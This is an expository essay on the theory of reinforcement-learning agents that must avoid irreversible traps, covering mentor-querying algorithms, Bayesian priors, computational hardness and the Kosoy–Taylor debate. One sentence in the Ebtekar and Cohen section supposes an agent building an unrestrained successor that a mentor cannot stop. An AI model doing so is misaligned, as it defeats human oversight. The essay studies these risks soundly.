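Plaut and colleagues first take an ordinary learner that is told the mentor's action after every round. They adapt it to ask the mentor with probability k/T in each round and learn only from the rounds in which it asks. If the original learner makes at most d mistakes, the adapted one makes at most about dT/k on average.

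The second step adds a check for unfamiliar states. The agent follows the learner's suggestion only if the mentor has taken the same action in some state within a distance ε of the current one. Otherwise it asks for help before acting. (Here ε is a distance, not the mentor's probability of acting optimally.) A mistake can now add at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe. The agent doesn't need to ask often, because a bounded region can hold only a limited number of states that are unfamiliar in this sense.

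In the third step, the same algorithm runs in an MDP. Each mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most Lε. If these changes add up to at most R over the whole run, the agent's path differs from the mentor's with probability at most R. A different path can reduce the agent's total reward by at most about T, so the regret is at most (T + 1)R.

Suppose the states lie on a line of length 1, with L = 1, d = 1 and a horizon of 100 million steps. The paper's formulas give k = 1 million and ε = 0.0001. The learner then makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.01. The regret is therefore about a million, or 1% of the largest possible reward, and the agent asks for help in about 1% of the steps.

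In n dimensions, the bounds on both the regret and the number of requests grow like

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

up to logarithms and constants. The exponent is 3/4 for one dimension, 5/6 for two and 21/22 for ten. To bring the regret bound down to 1% of the reward takes about 10¹² steps in two dimensions and 10⁴⁴ in ten. Traps may not be the reason, since Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier bound for infinite MDPs with recoverable errors has exactly the same exponent. They blame the number of states that the agent must ask about to cover the space, and expect that a set of demonstrations collected beforehand could reduce it considerably.

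### Compared with the optimum or with the mentor

Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, as most of the theory does, while Plaut and colleagues measure it against the mentor. They run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards, so an agent that enters a trap the mentor avoids adds to its regret at every later step.

Suppose two buttons are safe, and the first gives a reward of 1/2 while the second gives a reward of 1. If the mentor always presses the first, Plaut's agent can meet its standard by earning 1/2 per step. It never observes rewards, so it cannot learn that the second button is better. Kosoy's theorem does not apply here because the mentor never takes the optimal action. But if the mentor presses the second button even 1% of the time, Kosoy's agent learns that the button is safe and eventually earns close to 1 per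 step. Plaut's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the mentor always takes the same action in the same state.

The helper does not always need good judgement. In Maillard and colleagues' *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), the learner specifies a policy and asks for a rollout, a sample of what happens when that policy runs, which a good simulator might supply. In a large class of MDPs with traps, their algorithm has what they call an active regret of order √T and requests only about log T steps of rollouts. Plaut and colleagues object that the bounds also depend on roughly how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both the regret and the number of rollouts are linear. The method also requires a finite number of states.

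### A mentor in all computable environments

A follow-up, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), drops the restriction to MDPs and considers a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include all computable environments. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

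The agent normally follows its Bayes-optimal policy. Whenever that policy's expected value is −1 or less, a mentor takes over for a step. The agent also sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor, with a probability that falls like t^(−1/3), to learn from what the mentors do.

Let E be any event that a computer program can recognise from the history, and suppose the shortest such program has K bits. The agent's hypotheses include environments that behave normally until E first occurs and then give a reward of −L forever. Together, these environments have a probability of at least about 2^(−K), whatever the agent has seen so far. If L is at least a constant times 2^K, they bring the expected value after E below −1, so the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor has.

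Asymptotically optimal agents fall into traps because of the same kind of hypothesis. They must try every plan because the next attempt might lead to paradise. Here the agent could gain at most 1 but could lose L, so it leaves the first attempt to a mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually performs at least nearly as well as its best mentor. The number of steps at which it falls short by more than a fixed amount δ grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + δ). This comparison starts from the agent's own history, so it does not count past damage against the agent. Protection against traps therefore has to come from the safety theorem.

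That protection may require a lot of help. The bound on the expected number of safety takeovers is L · ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), where w is the prior probability of the true environment. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−100), the bound is about 6.9 million steps. Guarding against events that take ten more bits to describe makes L, and therefore the bound, about a thousand times larger.

The agent is also uncomputable, and it can't tell good novelty from bad, so it will also avoid beneficial outcomes that require more skill than any mentor has. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor that lacks its restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

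### Whether there is a competent mentor

In 2017, Kosoy called her assumptions about the mentor unrealistic for humans. She hoped to model the use of AI to prevent catastrophes, but her theorem requires a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe. She allowed for "corrupt" states, in which neither the mentor nor the reward signal is reliable, provided that the mentor never leads the agent into one and the agent can do nearly as well as possible without entering one.

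Even a tiny error rate in the mentor undermines the safety check, because the algorithm only tests whether the mentor's probability of taking an action is above zero. If a mentor might press the fatal button once in a million times, the agent will treat that button as safe and may then press it with no limit on how often.

Plaut's guarantees do not require a perfect mentor, but they ensure only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor. They therefore provide little safety if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe eventually. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is none, it may be better not to use AI for that purpose. This rule is reasonable for surgery, where experienced surgeons exist, but less useful for tasks that nobody yet knows how to do safely.

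Ebtekar and Cohen's mentor only has to know one safe thing to do, whereas an overseer who vetoes dangerous actions has to recognise all of them. But the mentor has to know a safe action in whatever situation the agent's earlier actions have created, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how feasible that is.

A competent mentor may also be unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* points out that human supervision may become impractical as the number of AI systems grows, and that an agent may have to act before help arrives. Plaut and colleagues answer that many risky systems, such as cars with backup drivers, already work alongside people, and that their agent needs less help over time. In ten dimensions, however, their formula still has the agent ask for help at random in about 534,000 of the first million steps, not counting its requests in unfamiliar states. The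 agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem.

*Learning When Not to Learn* replaces the mentor with the option to abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. The agent can instead commit to an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It knows that committing gives a positive reward in one familiar situation, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm has sublinear regret. But if all T situations are at distance T from the familiar one, committing might give 1 every time or 1 − LT every time. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, an agent that never commits misses a total reward of 1,000 in the first case, and an agent that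 commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. Abstaining reveals nothing about which case is true, so the agent faces the two-button problem with the option to wait.

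## The view that learnability is the wrong demand

Jessica Taylor debated the subject with Kosoy in comments on an early version of Kosoy's research agenda, and proposed giving up guarantees that cover every hypothesis. In the two-button problem, she thought the agent should rule out neither environment and should choose the action with the highest expected reward under a good prior. In her view, a guarantee of eventual optimality suits bounded optimisation problems but cannot apply to steering a whole civilisation.

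A prior gives each hypothesis ν a weight w(ν), and the weights sum to 1. The Bayes-optimal policy for a horizon of T steps is the policy π that maximises

Σ w(ν) · Total(π, ν, T)

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. This standard makes sense for any countable class, with or without traps. It also gives a sensible answer when a wrong press loses all the reward in μ₁ but only a hundredth of it in μ₂: the agent presses A unless it considers μ₂ more than 100 times as probable as μ₁.

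Kosoy's main objection is that an agent may do well on average over many possible worlds but terribly in the actual one. She calls one form of this problem "Bayesian paranoia". Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per step with its left arm down and 1 with it raised, but assigns 11% probability to the hypothesis that raising the arm leads to a reward of 0 forever. Raising the arm has an expected value of 0.89 per step, so the agent never does it. If raising the arm is actually safe, the agent's regret over T steps is 0.1T, and it never sees evidence that it was wrong.

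Kosoy also argues from human evolution. Natural selection shaped people who gathered berries and ran from lions, yet their descendants write code and design rockets. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes this as a hint that intelligence comes with some guarantee that holds across environments. Taylor replied that evolution tries many priors and keeps the ones that work, so it is no coincidence that people have a good one. Kosoy accepted this but said it doesn't explain why any simple prior works well in our world. If physics is simple enough, an agent with unlimited computing power could start out knowing it, but she knows of no similar argument for agents with limited computing power.

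The objections show how much the choice depends on the prior, but not that maximising expected reward is the wrong way to choose. If the 11% were justified, keeping the arm down would be right. Taylor agreed that specifying the right prior directly seems hard. She thought learning theory might help people choose one, but did not expect it to produce an algorithm that anyone should trust with large decisions.

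### A Bayes-optimal agent learns whatever is learnable

The two standards conflict less than this exchange suggests. If a countable class is learnable with a known horizon, the Bayes-optimal policies also learn it under any prior that gives every hypothesis positive weight.

To prove this, let σ be a family of policies, one for each T, with sublinear regret in every environment of the class, and let β be the Bayes-optimal policy for horizon T. The weighted average of Best(ν, T) doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising average reward is the same as minimising average regret. Therefore

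Σ w(ν) · Reg(β, ν, T) ≤ Σ w(ν) · Reg(σ, ν, T)

The right-hand side is sublinear. For any ε > 0, some finite set of hypotheses has all but ε/2 of the weight. The remaining hypotheses add at most εT/2 to the average, because regret never exceeds T. Once T is large enough, σ has regret at most εT/2 under each hypothesis in the finite set, so the average is at most εT.

Now take any environment μ in the class. No term in the left-hand sum is negative, so the term for μ alone cannot exceed the whole sum. Dividing by its weight gives

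Reg(β, μ, T) ≤ (average regret of β) / w(μ)

Since w(μ) is fixed and the average regret is sublinear, β has sublinear regret in μ.

Dividing by w(μ) matters in practice. If the average regret is √T and μ has weight 2^(−100), the bound drops below T only when T exceeds about 10⁶⁰.

The satellite with an unknown fatal launch day shows how a Bayes-optimal agent treats unlikely hypotheses. Suppose day i has probability 2^(−i) of being the fatal one, and the horizon is a million days. The Bayes-optimal agent launches on day 19, and its average regret is about 19. If day 19 is fatal, which has a probability of about one in 500,000, it loses everything. An agent that randomises its launch day to minimise its worst-case regret has a regret of at most about 1,414 in every environment. The Bayes-optimal agent does far better on average because it accepts the small risk of total loss. Each time the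 horizon doubles, it launches about one day later, so it avoids any particular fatal day once the horizon is long enough.

Conversely, if the average regret is sublinear under one prior with positive weights, the same division shows that the class is learnable. The choice of prior can therefore change how fast an agent learns a countable class, but not whether the class is learnable. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has vanishing average regret for some natural prior. She includes today's deep learning methods, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for them.

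Kosoy has also suggested how to keep part of the guarantee when the class is unlearnable. Suppose an agent first presses one of two unmarked buttons, and a wrong press halves all its later rewards. At every later step it pulls one of two levers, only one of which gives a reward. There are four equally likely hypotheses, and no policy learns them all, because either press is wrong in two of them. But we can merge the hypotheses into two, one for each lever, and treat the good button as the result of a coin toss inside each environment. The average over the prior stays the same, so the Bayes-optimal policy does too. The merged class is learnable with a regret of at most 1, because the agent needs only one pull to identify the good lever. This regret is measured against an agent that knows which lever is good but not which button.

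### Why AIXI can still stop exploring

Hutter proved the main inheritance result in his 2002 paper on self-optimizing policies. He showed that if some policy succeeds throughout a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy does too. The converse also holds, since the Bayes-optimal policy is itself a policy.

In 2010, Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI, Hutter's universal agent, is not asymptotically optimal. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for the class of all computable environments. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2015) defines its prior as giving each environment a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the environment's shortest description.

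The two theorems don't conflict. Hutter's requires a learnable class, and this one is unlearnable because it contains both button environments. Some policies, such as the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, are still asymptotically optimal in this class, but their existence doesn't make AIXI asymptotically optimal too.

The reason is that the inheritance proof includes everything a policy loses from the first step onward, whereas asymptotic optimality leaves out what an agent lost by exploring. A Bayes-optimal agent weighs that loss before exploring and may decide that the information isn't worth it. Leike and colleagues note that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring forever.

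An example from Cohen and colleagues shows how asymptotic optimality differs from learnability with a known horizon. A safe action always pays 1/2, and a second action pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though that step may never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent eventually stops trying the second action, so it is not asymptotically optimal. But the class is learnable with a known horizon T, because a policy can try the second action once, at step √T, and stay with it if it pays. By the inheritance theorem, an agent that maximises its expected total reward over T steps therefore learns the class as T grows. With a million steps ahead, a failed attempt loses half a unit and a successful one gains nearly half a million, so even a small chance of success justifies trying. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain is never more than about ten times the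 loss.

### Why it is hard to plan around traps

An agent with a good prior still has to find the Bayes-optimal policy. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that when there are traps, even approximating this policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. Kosoy has also stated that deciding whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard. She gives no proof with either statement, but one construction proves both.

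Suppose an agent walks down a corridor with n switches and sets each one up or down as it passes. Each hypothesis has a short list of settings, such as "switch 2 up, switch 5 down, switch 9 up". As soon as the agent makes any setting on the true hypothesis's list, it earns 1 per step forever. If it passes the last switch without making one, it earns 0 forever. Until the agent succeeds, it sees the same thing under every hypothesis, so it might as well choose all its settings in advance.

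Deciding whether some choice of settings succeeds under every hypothesis is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. Each switch is a true-or-false variable, and each list is a clause that at least one variable must satisfy. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) uses a similar construction, with one environment per clause, to study whether a single policy can be certain to reach a goal in every environment in a given set.

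Both of Kosoy's statements follow. Let N be the number of hypotheses. If some choice of settings succeeds under all of them, an agent that uses it has regret at most n, so the class is learnable. Otherwise, every choice fails under at least one hypothesis. Any policy, even a randomized one, fails with probability at least 1/N when averaged over the hypotheses, so its regret is at least T/N − n in some environment. The class is therefore learnable exactly when the satisfiability problem has a solution.

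When all the hypotheses have equal weight and the horizon is long, the best average reward per step is close to 1 if the satisfiability problem has a solution and at most 1 − 1/N if it doesn't. A planner whose average reward was always within, say, 1/(2N) of the optimum would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

Two switches and four hypotheses are enough to show the difficulty:

| Hypothesis | Settings that succeed |
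|---|---|
| 1 | First switch up, or second switch up |
| 2 | First switch up, or second switch down |
| 3 | First switch down, or second switch up |
| 4 | First switch down, or second switch down |

Each of the four ways to set the switches fails under exactly one hypothesis, so the class is unlearnable. If we remove any one hypothesis, some way to set the switches succeeds under the other three.

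The "small number" of hypotheses in Kosoy's statement must be able to grow with the size of the problem. When the hypotheses are deterministic, an agent's knowledge is the set of hypotheses it has not ruled out. With ten hypotheses and 1,000 states, there are about a million combinations of state and knowledge, and a computer can plan over all of them. With 100 hypotheses, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets. This fits Brunskill's finding in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* that a computer can efficiently find the Bayes-optimal policy in many problems with a finite set of possible worlds.

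### Deciding learnability when outcomes are random

Random outcomes make the problem harder. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two kinds of success with card games. In the first, one card is missing from a deck of 52. The agent can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes, but has only one guess at which card is missing. Once it has seen the other 51, which takes about 230 looks on average, it knows the answer for certain. In the second game, the deck has one duplicate card, and the agent can guess the card it has seen most often. With enough looks, its chance of being right gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it.

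Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1 forever, and the agent otherwise gets 0. Then a single policy learns the first game, while the second is learnable only with a known horizon. In general, when an agent that knew its environment could be certain of success, learnability with a known horizon means that an agent without that knowledge can bring its chance of success arbitrarily close to 1 in every environment at once.

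Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether this is possible is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input and unlimited time. It is probably harder than satisfiability. The hardness comes from a version of the corridor in which coin tosses set some of the switches and the agent has to respond to the results. Van der Vegt and colleagues show that in some problems of this general kind, a policy that is certain to succeed needs memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments.

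For any fixed number of environments, however, Chatterjee and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that, with two environments, an agent can gather evidence by repeatedly trying actions that sometimes take it out of its current region in one environment but never in the other. If it is still in the region after enough attempts, it acts as if it were in the environment where those actions never take it out. Learnability is at least decidable here, whereas no algorithm can decide the corresponding question when part of the current state may stay hidden throughout.

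A related problem is still hard with only two environments. When no policy can come arbitrarily close to certain success, it is NP-hard to approximate the best chance of success that a policy can guarantee in both environments. This result concerns the chance of success in the worse environment rather than the average under a prior, so it doesn't directly settle how hard Bayes-optimal planning is with two random hypotheses.

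Checking an arbitrary prior is so hard that Kosoy looks for special cases a computer can check quickly, such as the expanding safety envelope.

### How close a fast planner can come

Kosoy asked on a website for theoretical computer scientists whether a polynomial-time algorithm could approach Bayes-optimal performance in the long run despite traps. She posed the question separately for random and deterministic hypotheses. At the time, the only hardness results she knew of were for finding the exact optimum with random hypotheses. She later added that an answer had more or less resolved the matter. The problem is NP-hard even with deterministic hypotheses, and the best achievable accuracy is no better than about 1/N.

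Suppose each list in the corridor contains three different switches. An agent that sets every switch at random succeeds under each hypothesis with probability 7/8. A theorem by Johan Håstad implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an average success rate noticeably above 7/8, even when some choice of settings succeeds under every hypothesis. A polynomial-time agent's loss compared with the Bayes-optimal policy can therefore stay near 1/8 no matter how many hypotheses there are.

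Kosoy has since asked which natural approximations are feasible. She wants an algorithm that guarantees some share of the Bayes-optimal reward, and a proof that no fast algorithm can guarantee much more. For any prior over N hypotheses, one simple method guarantees a share of 1/N. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the best reward attainable under it, then follows the optimal policy for the hypothesis with the largest product. The Bayes-optimal policy can't earn more than the sum of all N products, so the agent earns at least 1/N of what that policy does.

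Another version of the corridor shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee much more. Suppose hypothesis i pays only if the agent sets switch i up and certain other switches down. Some pairs of hypotheses then conflict because each needs the other's switch down. If all hypotheses have equal weight, the best plan satisfies the largest set of hypotheses that don't conflict. Finding that set is the independent set problem, and it is NP-hard to find even a set within a factor of N^(1 − ε) of the largest, for any ε > 0. With a thousand hypotheses, a guarantee of a thousandth of the best possible reward is too weak to be useful, so any practical method has to rely on special structure in the prior.

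### Posterior sampling without traps

Without traps, a fast algorithm can come close to Bayes-optimal performance without computing the Bayes-optimal policy. No policy can earn more on average than the weighted average of Best(ν, T), and a learner with sublinear average regret falls short of this bound by only a sublinear amount. The Bayes-optimal policy can't exceed the bound either, so the learner falls short of that policy by at most a sublinear amount.

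Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, achieves this when the hypotheses are a short list of small MDPs without traps. It plans for one hypothesis at a time, so it doesn't have to account for everything it might learn. In *Dimensional regret without resets*, Kosoy proves a bound on average regret under a strict version of the no-traps condition. Under every hypothesis, all states must have the same long-run value, so the agent can't lose long-run value even through bad luck. The bound depends on how much states can differ in short-run value.

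With traps, Thompson sampling is no longer close to optimal. If the agent thinks button A is the good one with probability 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy presses A and succeeds 90% of the time. Thompson sampling presses A only 90% of the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kosoy remarks that, given enough time, an agent using Thompson sampling is more or less guaranteed to end up in any trap. The mentor in Kosoy's delegative algorithm is meant to prevent this.

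In work on approximate Bayesian planning, Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng prove that with high probability a simple algorithm performs close to the Bayes-optimal policy after a polynomial number of steps. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the guarantee leaves out those first steps, and one of them may be fatal. Arumugam and Singh, in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, define a measure of how complex a particular Bayesian planning problem is. Such a measure could help identify priors for which planning is feasible, even though it is intractable in the worst case.

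## Does a condition on the class explain anything, and does our world meet one?

Every positive result about traps has the form "if the hypotheses meet this condition, the agent can learn". Any such condition may only restate the assumption that the class of hypotheses is learnable, or it may be informative but false of our world. Kosoy raised the first doubt about her own proposals, and much of her argument with Taylor concerned the second.

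### A trap depends on how we divide the uncertainty

Suppose an agent in front of the two buttons considers μ₁ and μ₂ equally likely. Kosoy compares this with a single environment in which a hidden fair coin decides which button is good. In both cases, whichever button the agent presses, it is equally likely to earn T or nothing. Every policy has a regret of at least T/2 in one of the two original environments, but none has any regret in the coin environment, because even an agent that knew that environment perfectly would expect to earn only T/2. The coin environment also has no trap, since both buttons have an expected reward of 1/2 per step, whereas pressing B in μ₁ lowers the attainable reward per step from 1 to 0.

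To see this in general, let ξ be the mixture of all the hypotheses, meaning the environment that first draws a hypothesis ν with probability w(ν) and then behaves like it. The average regret of a policy π is

Σ w(ν) · Best(ν, T) − Total(π, ξ, T)

The first term depends on how we divide the mixture into hypotheses, while the second term and the best policy depend only on the mixture. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes this as a difference between epistemic uncertainty, which the agent is supposed to remove by learning, and aleatoric uncertainty, where it can only act on the probabilities. For the Bayes-optimal policy, the average regret equals what the agent would gain if someone told it at the start which hypothesis was true. This gain is T/2 with two hypotheses and zero with one.

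Merging hypotheses never raises the average regret, and when the horizon is known, merging all of them into one makes any prior trivially learnable. Splitting hypotheses never lowers the average regret and can raise it even in a game without traps. Suppose an agent guesses the tosses of a fair coin. If its only hypothesis is that the coin is fair, its regret is zero. Making every possible sequence of tosses a separate hypothesis raises its average regret over T tosses to T/2, although the agent plays the same way.

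Some traps remain after merging. If the hidden coin favours A with probability 0.9, pressing B lowers the long-run reward per step from 0.9 to 0.1, so B is still a trap, although the agent now knows that it is.

Merging also weakens the guarantee. Low regret in the coin environment means only that, averaged over how the coin lands, the agent does as well as anyone who can't see it. So Kosoy's complaint about good averages applies to any environments a designer merges.

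One could try to find a division that isn't arbitrary. For the password problem, Kosoy suggests treating the password as luck, because only brute force could find it. She uses sophistication, a concept from algorithmic statistics. An object can be described by a program, which must halt on every input, and some input data. Among the descriptions whose total length is close to the shortest possible, the one with the shortest program holds the object's structure in the program and its random details in the data. Hypotheses that share a program are then merged into one. The million or so environments with different 20-digit passwords would merge, and the agent would compete with one that knows a password exists but not what it is.

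Under this rule, nearly all the hypotheses about the corridor with a thousand doors and ten handles on each merge into one, because almost every sequence of safe handles is patternless. In that merged hypothesis, even the best policy almost certainly leads to death at some door, so the agent's regret is close to zero whatever it does. A corridor in which the third handle is always safe stays a separate hypothesis, with a pattern to learn. This seems a fair way to separate ignorance from bad luck, but it doesn't improve the agent's chances of survival.

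The rule also leaves the two buttons undecided, because they differ by a single bit and the definition allows descriptions a few bits longer than the shortest. Too much tolerance makes the rule useless, since a short program that runs any input as code for a limited time could then serve as the structure of nearly every environment that is quick to compute. Kosoy notes that the tolerance may need to be chosen carefully, and the regret bound she hopes to build on this is still a conjecture.

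Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is hard even in ordinary statistics. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that BALD, a popular score for deciding which data to collect, can be a highly inaccurate estimate of how much predictive uncertainty more data would eventually remove.

### What this does to the idea of a universal prior

A universal prior is meant to serve an agent in any environment, and for pure prediction something close to this exists. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the central argument. A mixture that gives hypothesis ν weight w(ν) assigns every sequence at least w(ν) times the probability that ν assigns it. If we measure loss in bits, so that a predictor loses 3 bits when an event it gave probability 1/8 occurs, the mixture's total loss exceeds ν's by at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits. For a hypothesis with weight 2^(−100), that is at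 most 100 bits, however long the sequence. Adding a hypothesis to the mixture lowers the other weights a little but does no other harm.

For prediction, it also doesn't matter how we divide the prior into hypotheses. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, compare two constructions. One gives each output the probability that a universal computer produces it when fed random bits as its program. The other takes a weighted sum of probabilistic hypotheses. They prove that both define the same set of priors. Every program for the universal computer begins with a code that selects some simpler machine, and the rest is that machine's input. Grouping the programs by these codes turns the first construction into the second. Some random bits that were part of the hypothesis then count as chance within a hypothesis, but the predictions stay the same.

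Neither property holds for an agent that acts among traps. Regrouping changes the agent's regret, and adding a single hypothesis can make a learnable class unlearnable. There is no largest learnable class, since it would have to contain both μ₁ and μ₂. A designer must therefore choose between incompatible learnable classes. Kosoy similarly concluded that it becomes less clear what "universal" could mean once the assumption concerns the whole prior instead of each environment.

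Sterkenburg doubts that any prior is universal even for prediction. No computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence, and the usual remedy is to allow predictors that no one can run. He contrasts the search for a universal prior with what he calls the establishment view among Bayesians, that a prior expresses assumptions which nothing can justify absolutely. That view is hard to avoid when environments can contain traps.

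### When a condition says more than "learnable"

Kosoy was tempted to say that our world may contain deadly dangers, but that by the time we face them we know enough to avoid them. She worried that this might just assume that the prior is learnable. Requiring a safe base policy does assume this, because any successful learning algorithm is itself such a policy.

A condition can be exactly equivalent to learnability and still explain it. A class of yes-or-no classification rules is learnable precisely when its VC dimension is finite. This number can be worked out from the rules alone, without designing a learner, and it shows roughly how much data a learner will need. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists similar dimensions for other kinds of learning. For reinforcement learning, it reports upper bounds without matching lower bounds, though a later note credits Foster and colleagues with significant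 progress. The theory has no such dimension for classes of environments with traps.

A reasonable test of a condition is whether someone can check it without first solving the learning problem. The expanding safety envelope condition passes this test for small MDPs, but some learnable classes don't meet the condition.

The laws of physics allow someone to build the two-button panel with a bomb behind either button and no label to show which. A class that contains every physically possible situation is therefore unlearnable, so any condition that our world meets must depend on which situations are common, not only on which are possible.

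A sceptic should change their mind if someone proved that a rich class is learnable, using premises such as how far effects spread and how rare hidden switches are. The premises could not mention policies or regret, and the division into hypotheses would have to be fixed beforehand. Someone more hopeful should give up on a proposed condition if it is as hard to check as learnability itself, or if it holds only after hypotheses are merged in a way that hides the dangers that matter.

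### A prior that expects to do well

Kosoy once sketched a prior that builds in the needed good fortune. Start from an ordinary universal prior ξ₀ and define a new prior ξ by

ξ(ν) = ξ₀(ν) · exp(−β · Reg(π, ν)) / Z

Here π is the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ with a little random error added, regret ranges from 0 to 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula reduces the weight of every hypothesis under which the agent would do badly compared with an agent that knew the truth. Because π and ξ depend on each other, the prior has to be a fixed point, meaning that the formula gives back the same prior when applied to it. Kosoy compares it to the equilibrium of a cooperative game in which one player picks the environment, the other picks the policy, and both want low regret. β controls how optimistic the agent is about its ability to learn, and the size of the random error controls how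 confident it is that it can learn despite some mistakes.

The formula is meant to correct agents like the one that accepts 0.9 per step instead of 1 because it assigns an 11% chance to raising its arm being fatal. Take β = 5 and ignore the random error. If the agent raises its arm, its regret is 0 where this is safe and 0.9 where it is fatal, so the probability of the fatal hypothesis drops from 11% to about 0.14%, and raising the arm is the best choice. But keeping the arm down is also a solution. The agent's regret is then 0.1 where raising is safe and 0 where it is fatal, so the probability of the fatal hypothesis rises to 17%, and keeping the arm down is the best choice. Kosoy suggests that one might keep only the solutions that no other solution improves on for both players, which here means raising the arm.

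With the two buttons, the formula makes the agent confident without any evidence. If the agent presses A, the weight of μ₂ falls by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The agent is then 99.3% sure that A is the good button, so pressing A is the best choice. Pressing B with 99.3% confidence in B is an equally good solution. In both cases, the agent is still wrong half the time.

Taylor called the proposal a "hack". It assumes the environment is favorable to the agent in some unspecified way, when we should expect it to be favorable only in the specific ways our knowledge of the world supports. She compared it to assuming things mysteriously end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity.

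The calculations support her. The formula lowers the probability of a danger because the danger would be harmful, regardless of the evidence for it. If raising the arm is fatal 11% of the time, the optimist who raises it has an 11% chance of dying but estimates the risk at about one in 700.

Kosoy's defence was that some optimism is part of rationality and has a good record. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, and they had few other ways to proceed. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Apart from that, the first serious worry she knew of about a physics experiment concerned a particle collider that opened in 2000. But Piet Hut and Martin Rees had already asked in 1983 whether accelerators might trigger a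 catastrophic change in the vacuum, and they took reassurance from the fact that cosmic rays had long been producing more energetic collisions without harm. This correction supports her broader point that people began to worry once they knew enough to name a specific danger.

### Is the world forgiving?

Relying on a mentor leaves open how the mentor learned to avoid traps. Children explore freely because their parents keep them out of traps, and the parents learned from earlier generations. But humanity as a whole had no mentor, so Kosoy asked how it has avoided traps so far. She tentatively answered that the environment is fairly favourable and that people know this on some level. One person or a small group can rarely lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely agree to try something unusual at the same time. Human history would then resemble learning with resets,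 where each life is one episode.

This gives more protection the more separate the trials are. Suppose ten societies each have a 10% chance of ruining themselves. The chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion if each can ruin only itself, but 65% if any one of them can ruin the rest. Kosoy accepted that her hypothesis is not reassuring where a small group can affect everyone, and gave AI as the example.

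Taylor objected that if lives were episodes of reinforcement learning, people would be born knowing what earlier lives had learned. In her view, history consists of summarising data, building models and communicating across time. Kosoy replied that her own claim was only about the kind of guarantee the process satisfies. Teaching is much easier than rediscovery, and each generation can start from what the last one knew.

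Kosoy's other evidence was evolution, which also works by trial and error. In billions of years it has never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life, and she saw little explanation for this except that destroying all life is hard. Taylor answered that most species have died out (biologists estimate more than 99%). Taylor also said she would not be satisfied with an outcome in which 99% of humans died, even if the survivors could rebuild.

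Both are right, because they refer to different rewards. The extinction of one species is a small setback for life as a whole but permanent for that species. Evolution's record is therefore evidence that life on Earth is hard to wipe out, but not that humanity is.

Survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to record the opposite outcome. Observers would find that life had survived whether their world was forgiving or dangerous but lucky. Partial disasters are more informative because they leave witnesses, or at least traces. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen released by microbes permanently changed the atmosphere. It may have killed much of the life that couldn't tolerate it, though how much is uncertain. So living things can irreversibly alter the whole planet by trial and error, and life adapted that time.

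### Foresight, luck and late warnings

Taylor's main examples were dangers that trial and error can't handle. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), for example, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and they destroy the ozone layer. Dealing with them took scientific and political knowledge that no one could have discovered alone in a lifetime. Kosoy replied that CFCs never gave a small group the power to destroy humanity, and that as far as she knew, people acted only after some damage was apparent.

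The timing favours Taylor's account more than Kosoy's. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Scientists did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985. Kosoy's account fits the main international treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, better than the 1978 ban. She is right that the mistake was survivable, since the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

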